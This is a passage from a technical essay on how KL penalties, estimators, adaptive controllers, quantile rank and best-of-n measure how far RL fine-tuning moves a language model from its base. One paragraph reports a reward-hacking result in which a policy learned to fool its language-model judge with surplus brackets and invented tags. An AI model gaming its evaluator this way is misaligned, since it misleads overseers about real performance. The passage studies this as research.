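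Masked diffusion models, which start with every token hidden and reveal them in random order, have the same problem. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) solved the guided process exactly for a model with no errors. Guidance gives the tilted distribution for one-token outputs but generally not for two-token outputs. If the two tokens together always determine whether the output belongs to the desired class c, their solution amounts to multiplying the output's probability given c by the average of p(c | first token)^(w−1) and p(c | second token)^(w−1).

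An output that certainly belongs to the class can therefore lose probability because its tokens are ambiguous when considered one at a time. If each token alone makes the class only 50% likely, the factor at w = 5 is 1/16. The factor is 1 for an output whose tokens occur in no other class. Exact tilting would not change the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities.

### Training for a limited time

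KL-regularized training reaches the tilted policy only if it runs all the way to the optimum. A simple model shows the effect of stopping early. Let each update multiply every output's probability by the exponential of η times its penalized reward, r − λ log(π/π0), and then rescale. Starting from the base policy, k updates produce a tilted policy with coefficient

β_k = (1/λ) · [1 − (1 − ηλ)^k],

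which rises towards 1/λ as training continues. If there is no penalty, β_k is simply ηk. Take η = 0.1 and stop after 100 updates. With λ = 0.05, the nominal tilt coefficient is 20 and the policy has reached 7.9. With λ = 0, the nominal coefficient is infinite and the policy has reached 10. The length of training explains most of the departure in both runs, and the penalty explains little. (Updates to a real network are noisier, and changing one output's probability also changes others', so the trained policy need not be a tilted version of the base at all.)

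Zero-penalty training is now common. According to the RLHF Book, the GLM-5 recipe removes the penalty, and the Kimi K2 and K3 recipes use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In tests for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe sets it to zero. In one zero-penalty run with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

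Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty and leaves pure reward maximization, so any policy that earns the maximum reward is optimal. Which of these policies the run approaches, and how far it gets, depends on the starting point, the size and number of updates, and which good outputs the model happens to sample.

The result also depends on the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without a penalty. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 72.9% when fixed rules checked the answers, but fell to 1.9% when another language model judged them. In a smaller run of the second kind, the policy had learned to fool its judge with surplus brackets and invented tags. With a KL penalty, the model trained with a language-model judge reached 55.5%.

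When training stops can also change which abilities a model gains. In a zero-penalty run on harder mathematics, Ackermann and colleagues found that accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% at step 250 to 87.9% at the end. A developer who stopped at 250 steps and one who stopped at 1,000 would report the same coefficient for different policies.

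### Resetting the reference

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, so that the penalty applies only to movement since the last reset. If each round reaches its optimum, the tilts accumulate. The first round gives π_1 ∝ π0 exp(βr), the second gives π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(βr) ∝ π0 exp(2βr), and after m rounds

π_m ∝ π0 exp(mβr).

Running m ideal rounds at β is equivalent to running one round at mβ. Someone who knows β but not the number of resets would underestimate the tilt by a factor of m.

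In practice, a round of training does not produce exactly the tilted policy. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model for eight rounds on two tasks: choosing the next safety test to run and choosing the next step in checking a physics problem. Each task had few enough options for them to measure the probabilities directly. To recover the coefficient, they used the fact that for two tilted versions of the same policy, the KL divergences in the two directions sum to the difference in coefficients times the difference in mean rewards.

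With λ = 0.375, eight ideal rounds would give a tilt coefficient of 21.3. The measured values correspond to coefficients of about 7.0 on the first task and 6.2 on the second, roughly a third of the nominal tilt. With penalties of 1.5 or more, the effective coefficient on the safety-testing task was close to the nominal one. Song and Zhu attribute the shortfall at weaker penalties to the limited number of updates and samples. This is plausible, since a weaker penalty sets a more distant target.

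The formula implies that a weaker penalty can replace resets, and Ackermann and colleagues tested this. They trained models to summarize forum posts and used a larger reward model to measure quality. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, standard training with a tuned penalty produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time, and training with resets raised this to 78.1%. No fixed penalty they tried matched the resets. For the larger of two Qwen models, however, the two methods were nearly tied, at 82.5% and 82.0%.

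They attribute the advantage to the path training takes. Training past the point where the reward levels off seems to lead the model to regions where small parameter changes hardly affect the reward, and where the reward model was also more accurate. The evidence for this is mostly correlational, and resets also take many more training steps. Whatever the cause, two procedures with the same ideal target produced policies of clearly different quality.

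### Preferences without exceptions

In DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, the penalty can lose its hold even when the coefficient is finite and training runs to the end. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, let

h = log(π(y⁺)/π0(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π0(y⁻)),

which measures how far training has separated the two. DPO minimizes −log σ(λh), where σ is the logistic function. If people prefer y⁺ with probability P, the best value is h = β log(P/(1 − P)). At β = 10, that is 22 nats for P = 0.9 and 46 nats for P = 0.99. At P = 1 it is infinite for every positive β, so the optimal policy never produces the rejected response, however strong the penalty.

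*Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues pointed this out. The case is less unusual than it sounds. If a dataset compares two responses only once, the recorded preference is 100% even when half of all people would have chosen the other response. The loss flattens as h grows, so a finite run stops at a finite separation, but the size of that separation depends on the number of updates.

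Azar and colleagues' alternative to DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds of a preference with the preference probability, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss pulls h towards β/2, or 5 nats at β = 10, even when one response always wins. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

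A finite h still does not determine how far the policy is from the base policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that neither method properly enforces the KL penalty, because the responses in the preference data are not distributed like the base policy's outputs. Both losses depend only on the gap between the two responses in each pair. If training makes both responses a thousand times less likely, h and the loss stay the same, regardless of which other responses gain the lost probability.

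## Realized KL divergence as the setting to hold fixed

A developer can choose a target KL divergence instead of a coefficient, then measure the trained policy's KL divergence from the imitation policy and adjust the coefficient until it reaches the target. This realized KL depends only on the two policies, so it includes the effects of reward scale, tails, context and the length of training.

Measuring realized KL divergence requires outputs from the new policy and the probability of each one under both policies. For a language model, this takes one extra pass through the base model. It is harder for guided diffusion because the sampler does not readily provide the probability of its outputs.

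### Estimating KL from samples

No one can sum over every possible text, so developers estimate KL divergence from samples. The plain method draws outputs from the new policy and averages log(π(y)/π0(y)). Its expected value is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values can be negative, and so can the average of a small sample. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explains two less noisy alternatives. With ρ = π0(y)/π(y), the three estimates from one output are

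k1 = −log ρ, k2 = (log ρ)²/2, k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The third estimate adds ρ − 1 to the plain estimate. The mean of ρ under the new policy is Σ π(y) · π0(y)/π(y) = 1, provided the new policy can still produce everything the base can, so the added term has mean zero. It also makes every value non-negative, because ρ − 1 is never smaller than log ρ. The squared estimate is biased.

The table applies all three to two cases from earlier sections. In the first, the base chooses evenly between two options and the new policy chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The second is the four-output policy tilted at β = 5.

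| Estimate | 60–40 choice: mean | Standard deviation | Tilt at β = 5: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1, plain | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 4.25 | 1.2 |
| k2, half the square | 0.0199 | 0.004 | 9.75 | 2.4 |
| k3 | 0.0201 | 0.005 | 4.25 | 144 |

When the policies are close, k3 is far better than the plain estimate. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true value takes eight samples with k3 and about 9,700 with the plain estimate. When the policies are far apart, the plain estimate is better. Output A contributes 0.6 nats to the mean of k3 but appears about once in 58,000 samples, so k3 comes out too low in most samples of ordinary size. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compared the estimates on random policies over 100 options, roughly half a nat apart. There k3 had the lowest error overall, and the squared estimate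 did well with few samples but stopped improving with more because of its bias.

For text, the divergence can be estimated from whole responses or token by token. The plain estimate is the same either way, because the logarithms of the token ratios add up to the logarithm of the whole ratio, but k3 differs. For a response made of 1,000 independent 60–40 choices, with a true divergence of 20.1 nats, computing k3 at each choice and summing gives a standard deviation of 0.17 nats per response, against 6.3 for the plain estimate. Computing k3 once from the whole response's ratio nearly always gives the plain estimate minus 1, because ρ is practically zero.

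*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes another improvement to the plain estimate, a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces a random term with its exact mean wherever that mean can be computed. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so the estimator can compute the divergence of each next-token choice exactly and has to sample only the preceding text.

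The samples must also come from the policy being evaluated. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only on tokens drawn from that policy. On other tokens it still gives a non-negative number, but not the KL divergence in either direction. In the β = 5 example, averaging k3 over the base policy's outputs gives about 20,900, while the divergence is 4.25 nats in one direction and 7.9 in the other.

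KL(π‖π0) is an average over the new policy's outputs, so it increases a lot when the policy adds new behaviour but only a little when it loses old behaviour. If a policy drops half of the base's outputs and keeps the rest in proportion, this divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. KL(π0‖π), which averages over the base's outputs, is infinite in the same case. The two directions are nearly equal for the 60–40 choice, at 0.0201 and 0.0204 nats. A report of realized KL therefore needs to state the direction when the policies are far apart.

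### A correct estimate can give the wrong penalty

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence as well as its value, and here Tang and Munos found mistakes in widely used software. The divergence depends on the policy in two ways, through which outputs it samples and through the log-ratio of each output. Differentiating an estimate on a fixed batch captures only the second. For the plain estimate, that part averages to

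E_π[∇ log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

A penalty implemented this way adds noise and does not hold the policy near the base at all, whatever its coefficient. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(π0‖π) instead, the opposite direction from the one intended. The best policy under that penalty is

π(y) = λ π0(y)/(c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one.

Reversing the penalty can produce a very different policy. In the four-output example with λ = 1, the intended penalty gives output D a probability of 8.8% and a divergence of 0.38 nats. The reversed penalty gives D a probability of 56% and a divergence, measured in the usual direction, of 1.95 nats. The reversed penalty mostly penalizes giving low probability to outputs the base policy favors, and only weakly penalizes concentrating probability on an output the base policy rarely produces. A one-line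 code change can therefore produce a fivefold difference in divergence with the same λ, reward and base policy.

When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics, the correct gradient and the k3 gradient gave similar rewards at each level of KL. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to its base for the two gradients to agree. The difference was large when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters. The policies started far apart, and the k3 version made little progress in reducing the divergence. Gradients computed token by token also missed each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, and including that effect sped up learning.

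Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, where training treats it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested both options at coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimate and placement | Gradient | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
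| k1 in the loss | zero on average | unstable at some coefficients |
| k3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| k3 in the loss | biased | stable |

The last row, k3 in the loss, is the usual form in GRPO. For Qwen at λ = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat it by an average relative gain of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Putting either estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient. In a further test, every version with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss.

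These gradient errors don't affect a separate measurement of realized KL, so a developer who records the plain average during training can see how far the policy has moved even when the penalty doesn't have the effect its coefficient suggests.

### Adjusting the coefficient to hit a target

An early control rule comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO. After each policy update, the algorithm measures the KL divergence d and compares it with a target:

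- if d is more than 1.5 times the target, it doubles λ;
- if d is less than the target divided by 1.5, it halves λ;
- otherwise it leaves λ alone.

With a target of 0.01 nats, for example, a measured divergence of 0.02 doubles the penalty coefficient λ for the next update. The starting value of λ hardly matters, because a few doublings or halvings correct it. The argument for adapting λ was that a single value rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one problem.

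On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the adaptive rule scored 0.68 to 0.74, depending on its target. Fixed coefficients between 0.3 and 10 scored 0.62 to 0.72, so adapting the coefficient helped only slightly, if at all. PPO's other method, which clips the change in each action's probability, reached 0.82 and became the standard version.

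This rule measures divergence from the policy just before the update, so it limits each step but not the total distance from imitation. Suppose a policy chooses actions from a normal distribution with fixed variance, and each of 100 updates shifts the mean enough to produce a divergence of 0.01 nats. If the shifts are all in independent directions, the total divergence is 1 nat. If they are all in the same direction, the total is 100 nats, because divergence grows with the square of the distance the mean has moved.

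Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, controlled the distance from the original language model. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and noticed that runs with the same penalty coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. Reward, base policy and λ were all the same, so this is about as direct a demonstration as one could ask for that the coefficient does not fix the distance. For some experiments they therefore adjusted λ with a proportional controller, which reacts in proportion to the error. The error is

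e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

and each update multiplies λ by 1 + Ke, where K is a small constant. If the target is 10 nats and the measured value is 15, the raw error is 0.5 and the limit reduces it to 0.2. With K = 0.1, λ rises by 2%. At that rate it takes 35 updates to double, so one noisy batch cannot upset training, but the controller is slow to respond to a policy that is moving fast.

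The delay can harm training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) shows a PPO run with an adaptive controller and a starting λ of 0.05 in which the reward began to fall partway through. The policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL penalty outweighed the reward. The paper's own training method gave steadier control with a fixed λ, and the choice between 0.1 and 1 directly set the level of divergence it reached. A coefficient can therefore control divergence within one well-behaved setup, but the divergence each value produces has to be measured again for the next setup.

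A target KL divergence can also be unreachable. With a pass-or-fail reward and a base policy that already passes 95% of the time, no tilt can diverge from the base policy by more than about 0.05 nats. A controller with a target of 0.15 nats would keep lowering the penalty λ, and any further divergence would have to come from changes unrelated to the reward. Controllers therefore need a minimum value for λ.

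Practice has since moved back towards using a fixed coefficient or no KL penalty. GRPO normally uses a fixed coefficient, as did the TÜLU 2 experiments described earlier. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025) lists DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, among the methods that drop the KL constraint, and several recent large-scale recipes also drop it. The penalty may still be useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from outputs written by slightly older versions of itself. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, a fixed λ of 0.005 stabilized such runs when KL was estimated with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

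Some researchers still use controllers that adjust the coefficient to reach a target KL divergence when they want comparable runs. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed coefficient gave different KL divergences at different model sizes, so they held the divergence at 0.15 nats. In one run, this required coefficients from 0.05 to 7.76. Yet the outcome they were studying was nearly the same when they repeated the runs with a fixed coefficient.

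### A separate coefficient for each state

One controller for a whole batch cannot correct for differences between prompts or states. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues solve for a new β in each state in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026). Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model on a single hard problem, such as writing a faster program for a graphics processor. A state is an earlier solution that the model tries to improve. At each training step, the model makes 64 attempts from each of eight starting states, and only the best solution from the whole run counts.

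The training objective for a state is log E[exp(βr)], the cumulant function from earlier, with the mean taken over the current policy's attempts. Its gradient weights each attempt by exp(βr)/E[exp(βr)], which is the likelihood ratio of a tilted policy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to find a constant β that worked well across tasks, because a large β made training unstable early on, when an occasional attempt was much better than the rest, and a small β gave almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny.

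They therefore fix the KL divergence of the reweighted attempts at log 2, or 0.693 nats, and find the β that produces it. Keeping exactly half of the attempts with equal weight would give the same divergence. For N attempts, the weights and the divergence are

q_i = exp(βr_i)/Σ_j exp(βr_j) and KL = Σ_i q_i log(N q_i).

The divergence never falls as β rises, so bisection can find the β that gives a chosen divergence. Each step tests the midpoint of an interval that contains the answer and keeps the half that still contains it. For example, four attempts might have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

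| β tried | KL (nats) | β must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.439 | |
| 2 | 0.931 | 1 and 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.720 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.587 | 1.25 and 1.5 |
| 1.375 | 0.656 | 1.375 and 1.5 |
| 1.4375 | 0.689 | 1.4375 and 1.5 |

The search settles at β = 1.446, which gives the attempts weights of 1%, 4%, 18% and 77%. If the rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, β is ten times larger, 14.46, and the weights are the same. A constant β of 2 would give a KL divergence of 0.93 nats in the first group and 0.025 in the second. If the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 30, β falls to about 0.09, which gives the outlier 81% of the weight and leaves 19% for the others.

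Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to them therefore has no effect on the weights. But if 40 of the 64 attempts tie for the top score, the divergence cannot exceed log(64/40), or 0.47 nats, so no β reaches the target. Yuksekgonul and colleagues restrict the method to continuous rewards and leave pass-or-fail problems to future work.

They tested the adaptive rule on writing a fast program for a matrix operation on an H100 processor. With everything else in place, the fastest program ran in 1,203 microseconds with the adaptive β and 1,484 with a constant β of 2. Training on the ordinary mean reward gave 1,986, and searching without any training gave 2,061. The best human entry took 1,371. With the constant β, improvement slowed later in training, as they had expected. The comparison covers only one task and one constant, and they acknowledge that a β schedule tuned to the task might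 have narrowed the gap.

The log 2 in this method is a distance from the *current* policy, so it does not measure departure from the original model. As with PPO's rule, steps of a fixed size can add up to a small or a very large total. A gradient step also does not take the policy all the way to the reweighted distribution. To hold the policy near the original model, TTT-Discover uses a separate KL penalty with a fixed, hand-picked coefficient of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.01 for algorithm design. It solves only for the coefficient that sets the size of each update.

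Setting the same divergence in every state can also lose value. In the earlier example with two tasks of different value, splitting the same total divergence equally lost $1.72 of a possible $9.25. The equal split makes more sense in TTT-Discover, where the aim is to get a useful learning signal from every state and reward differences shrink as the solutions improve.

### Does KL predict over-optimization?

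A fixed KL target is worth the effort only if KL predicts something developers care about. The best-known evidence comes from Gao and colleagues' comparison of gold and proxy rewards. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gain in gold reward followed two simple curves:

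best-of-n: d(a − bd), reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the methods. The best-of-n curve passed a real test. They chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The curves also show that a KL target wrong by a factor of two loses fairly little of the possible gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Stopping at half the ideal KL keeps 91% of the best possible gain with best-of-n and 95% with reinforcement learning. Going to twice the ideal keeps 83% and 92%.

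The ideal KL changes with the reward model, because a and b vary with the reward model's size and training data. It changed little with policy size. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger one gained less from optimization.

The most direct evidence on which setting to hold fixed is that when Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient λ, the gold reward at any given KL stayed the same. A larger λ only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the training early would. Once realized KL was known, knowing λ as well did not help predict true quality. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to other training settings.

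Later work gives one reason for that caution. In Tang and Munos's mathematics experiment, the reward was an exact check of the answer, and runs with stronger regularization reached the same reward at a lower KL. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that a penalty raised the proxy score at each KL but left the gold score unchanged. The two results are compatible if a penalty helps a policy get more of whatever reward it is trained on at a given KL. When that reward is right, the penalty improves the policy, so two runs with equal KL but different λ can differ in quality.

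KL was a much worse predictor across methods because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n. This is partly because best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while reinforcement learning builds each policy on the last. Best-of-n's KL grows only about as fast as log n. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as with the 100 updates in a single direction above.

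### Does KL predict forgetting?

The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting seems to hold across training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues found it in both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, for language models and for models that control robots. They computed the divergence on the new task, so a developer can measure it without deciding in advance which old abilities to test.

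The proposed explanation is that a new task usually has many solutions, and reinforcement learning tends towards those close to the original model because it learns from the model's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning copies whatever solutions the training data contains. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 20% of the time, almost always in its usual format, but once in 1,000 attempts in a textbook's format. Reinforcing its own correct answers raises its accuracy to 100%, with a KL divergence from the original model of log 5, or 1.6 nats. Training it to copy the textbook also raises its accuracy to 100%, but the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Although the two models are equally accurate, the finding suggests that the second would have forgotten more.

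The relation is empirical, not guaranteed. KL on the new task does not limit changes on other prompts, so a model could in principle be unchanged on the new task and badly degraded elsewhere. KL on the new task works as a predictor to the extent that changing a network's shared parameters for one kind of prompt also changes its behavior on others.

### Changes that earn no reward

The textbook example also shows why KL is a poor measure of optimization strength. The chain rule splits the divergence into two parts:

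KL(π‖π0) = KL(reward distribution under π ‖ reward distribution under π0) + E_π[KL(π(· | r) ‖ π0(· | r))].

The first part measures how much the policy has changed the frequency of each reward. The second measures how much it has changed the relative frequencies of outputs with the same reward. Tilting leaves the second part at zero because outputs with equal rewards get equal multipliers. Best-of-n does too if it breaks ties at random. In the textbook example, the first part is 1.6 nats for both models, and the remaining 5.3 nats in the second model come from the format.

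The second part can easily be larger. Suppose a reply contains 20 words with both a British and an American spelling, and the base policy uses each spelling half the time, independently for each word. A policy that always uses the British spelling has a KL divergence of 20 log 2, or 13.9 nats, from the base. If the reward doesn't depend on spelling, this divergence doesn't increase it. Raising a pass rate from 10% to 90% by tilting takes 1.76 nats, about an eighth as much.

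Two policies with equal KL from the base policy can have very different rewards. If the base passes a test 20% of the time, a policy that always passes can be 1.61 nats away from it. A policy that still passes 20% of the time can be equally far away if it always uses a greeting that the base used in one reply out of five. Both policies would meet a controller's target of 1.61 nats.

The greeting is a departure from imitation, so KL should include it, but it doesn't make the optimization any stronger. Even the first part of the divergence is an unreliable measure of optimization strength. A policy can change its reward distribution without raising the mean, and when rewards are heavy-tailed, a tiny divergence can bring an enormous gain. Because KL is an average, a small value also only weakly limits how much more likely a rare, harmful output has become.

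## Quantile rank under the base policy

Quantile rank measures how strongly a policy selects for reward. It depends only on how the policy's outputs score relative to the base policy's, so adding a greeting or switching to British spelling does not affect the rank unless the change affects the reward.

The idea comes from *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky assumes an ordering of outcomes from worst to best and some way to measure how large a set of outcomes is. The measure is the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, expressed in bits:

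bits = log₂(1/share).

Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes gives 2 bits, because 2/8 of the outcomes are at least that good. Reaching a one-in-a-million outcome gives about 20 bits. Yudkowsky interprets the number as how surprising such a good outcome would be if nothing were optimizing for it, and concedes that nobody could calculate it exactly for most real problems.

A policy is an easier case because the base policy supplies the reference and can be sampled. In the four-output example, the base policy produces D 1% of the time, so D scores 6.6 bits. It produces C or better 10% of the time, so C scores 3.3 bits. B scores 1.3 bits and A scores 0.

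Since a policy produces many different outputs, the measure also needs an average. Averaging the bits gives a lot of weight to rare successes. A policy that produces a one-in-a-million output half the time and the worst possible output the other half averages about 10 bits, while one that always lands at the edge of the top tenth has only 3.3. Averaging ranks avoids this. The quantile rank of an output y is the fraction of base-policy outputs that score below it, plus half the fraction that tie with it:

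rank(y) = P₀(r(y′) < r(y)) + ½ P₀(r(y′) = r(y)),

where y′ is an output drawn from the base policy. The erratic policy has a mean rank of 0.5, and the consistent one has 0.9.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy's mean rank equals its win rate against the base policy. The win rate is the chance that an output from the policy outscores an independent output from the base policy, with ties counting half. The base policy's own mean rank is therefore always 0.5. In the four-output example, A, B, C and D have ranks of 0.30, 0.75, 0.945 and 0.995. The tilted policy's mean rank is 0.71 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5.

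### Rank and reward scale

Only comparisons between rewards enter the formula. Multiplying every reward by 100, cubing it or taking its exponential leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, and so leaves every rank unchanged. A mean rank of 0.76 means that the policy beats its base about three times in four, whatever the units of the reward. (A change of units at a fixed β still changes the tilted policy, but the mean rank changes with it.)

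For normally distributed rewards, the mean rank has a simple formula. Since tilting only shifts the distribution by βσ², the difference between a tilted output's reward and an independent base output's reward is normal, with mean βσ² and standard deviation σ√2. The chance that it is positive is

mean rank = Φ(βσ/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At β = 1, standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 3 give mean ranks of 0.64, 0.76 and 0.98. The KL divergence in this case is β²σ²/2, so the mean rank is also Φ(√KL), and each number determines the other. Outside the tilted family they can separate completely. The policy in the previous section that always uses one greeting is 1.61 nats from its base and has a mean rank of 0.5.

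### Objections to counting ranks

mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum review of several proposals, objects that Yudkowsky's measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Another forum post, *How to measure optimisation power*, makes a similar point about danger: an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear.

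One attempted repair in the review measures the share of expected utility under the default distribution that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. It measures every utility from the worst outcome so that the share does not depend on where the utility scale has its zero. In the four-output example, D contributes 0.03 of the base policy's mean reward of 0.51, a share of 1/17, so D scores log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits.

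mattmacdermott rejects this measure because it is sensitive to an imaginary outcome with a hugely negative utility and no chance of happening. The objection is sound, but the review gets the direction of the effect wrong when it claims that such an outcome can make the measure arbitrarily low. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 raises D from 4.1 to 6.6 bits, which is Yudkowsky's original figure. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the real ones all become about equally far above it, and only their probabilities still matter.

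Another proposal, from John Wentworth, turns a utility function u into a probability distribution proportional to 2^u and scores a policy by how well its outcomes match that distribution. Each extra unit of utility then counts as one extra bit. Doubling the utility scale doubles the bits, so this measure has the same units problem as β.

A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that the whole difficulty is choosing the default distribution, for example deciding how likely a taco is to appear in a desert if nobody is trying to get one. A policy that starts from imitation mostly avoids this problem, because its base policy is the default.

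The same reader objects that the measure ignores effort. Suppose one button brings about the best possible world and the button next to it delivers a taco. The two are equally easy to press, but pressing them scores very different numbers of bits. This seems a fair objection to rank as a measure of ability. It matters less to a designer worried about an exploitable reward, who needs to know how high the outputs rank, regardless of how easy they were to produce.

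### Quantilizers and best-of-n

Some methods use a rank as their setting. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a 2016 workshop paper, samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's outputs, ranked by reward. The definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among outputs tied at the cutoff in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.05 in the four-output example, the top 5% contains D's 1 percentage point and 4 of C's 9, so the quantilizer produces D 20% of the time and C 80%.

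If there are no ties, every output in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/q). The ranks are spread evenly between 1 − q and 1, so the mean rank is 1 − q/2. At q = 0.05, the KL divergence is 3.00 nats and the mean rank is 0.975.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, while optimizing as hard as possible might select only bad apples. (The next section covers the formal limit on harm.) *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization in this way restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly, which reduces performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

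Best-of-n sets a rank less directly. The best of n independent samples has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ when there are no ties. The density of the rank is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a constant density of 1 under the base policy. The mean rank is

∫₀¹ u · n uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1).

The likelihood ratio is n uⁿ⁻¹, and the mean of log u under best-of-n is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

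At n = 16, the mean rank is 0.94 and the divergence is 1.84 nats, whatever the reward's scale or tails. A quantilizer with the same mean rank has a divergence of 2.14 nats.

### When the best-of-n formula is too high

Many papers treat log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. Best-of-n outputs 0 only if all n samples are 0, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. As n grows, the mean rank approaches 0.75 instead of 1, because an output of 1 ties with half of the base policy's outputs.

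The formula fails when the same output is likely to turn up more than once among the n samples. Suppose an output has base probability ε. Best-of-n can select it only if at least one sample produces it, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Its likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed

(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε.

For a rare output this is about n, but for a common one it is at most 1/ε, however many samples one draws.

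If all rewards are distinct and no output has a probability above δ under the base policy, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ = 0.00001, the error is below 0.005 nats. Long, varied texts easily meet this condition, but short factual answers may not. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was a loose bound when n was about 20. They propose an estimator based on the probability of the selected output, which closely followed the true divergence in their numerical examples. They also conjecture that the estimator's mean is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random tests support this, but it has not been proved.

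The requirement of distinct rewards matters because a pass-or-fail reward gives a large share of outputs the same score, even when each text is extremely rare. If half of the base policy's outputs pass and best-of-n breaks ties at random, the divergence is the same as in the 0-or-1 example.

Gao and colleagues are among those who used the formula, when they compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Any error in the formula would overstate how much KL divergence best-of-n needed, so correcting it could only strengthen their finding that reinforcement learning used far more.

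### Tilting the rank instead of the reward

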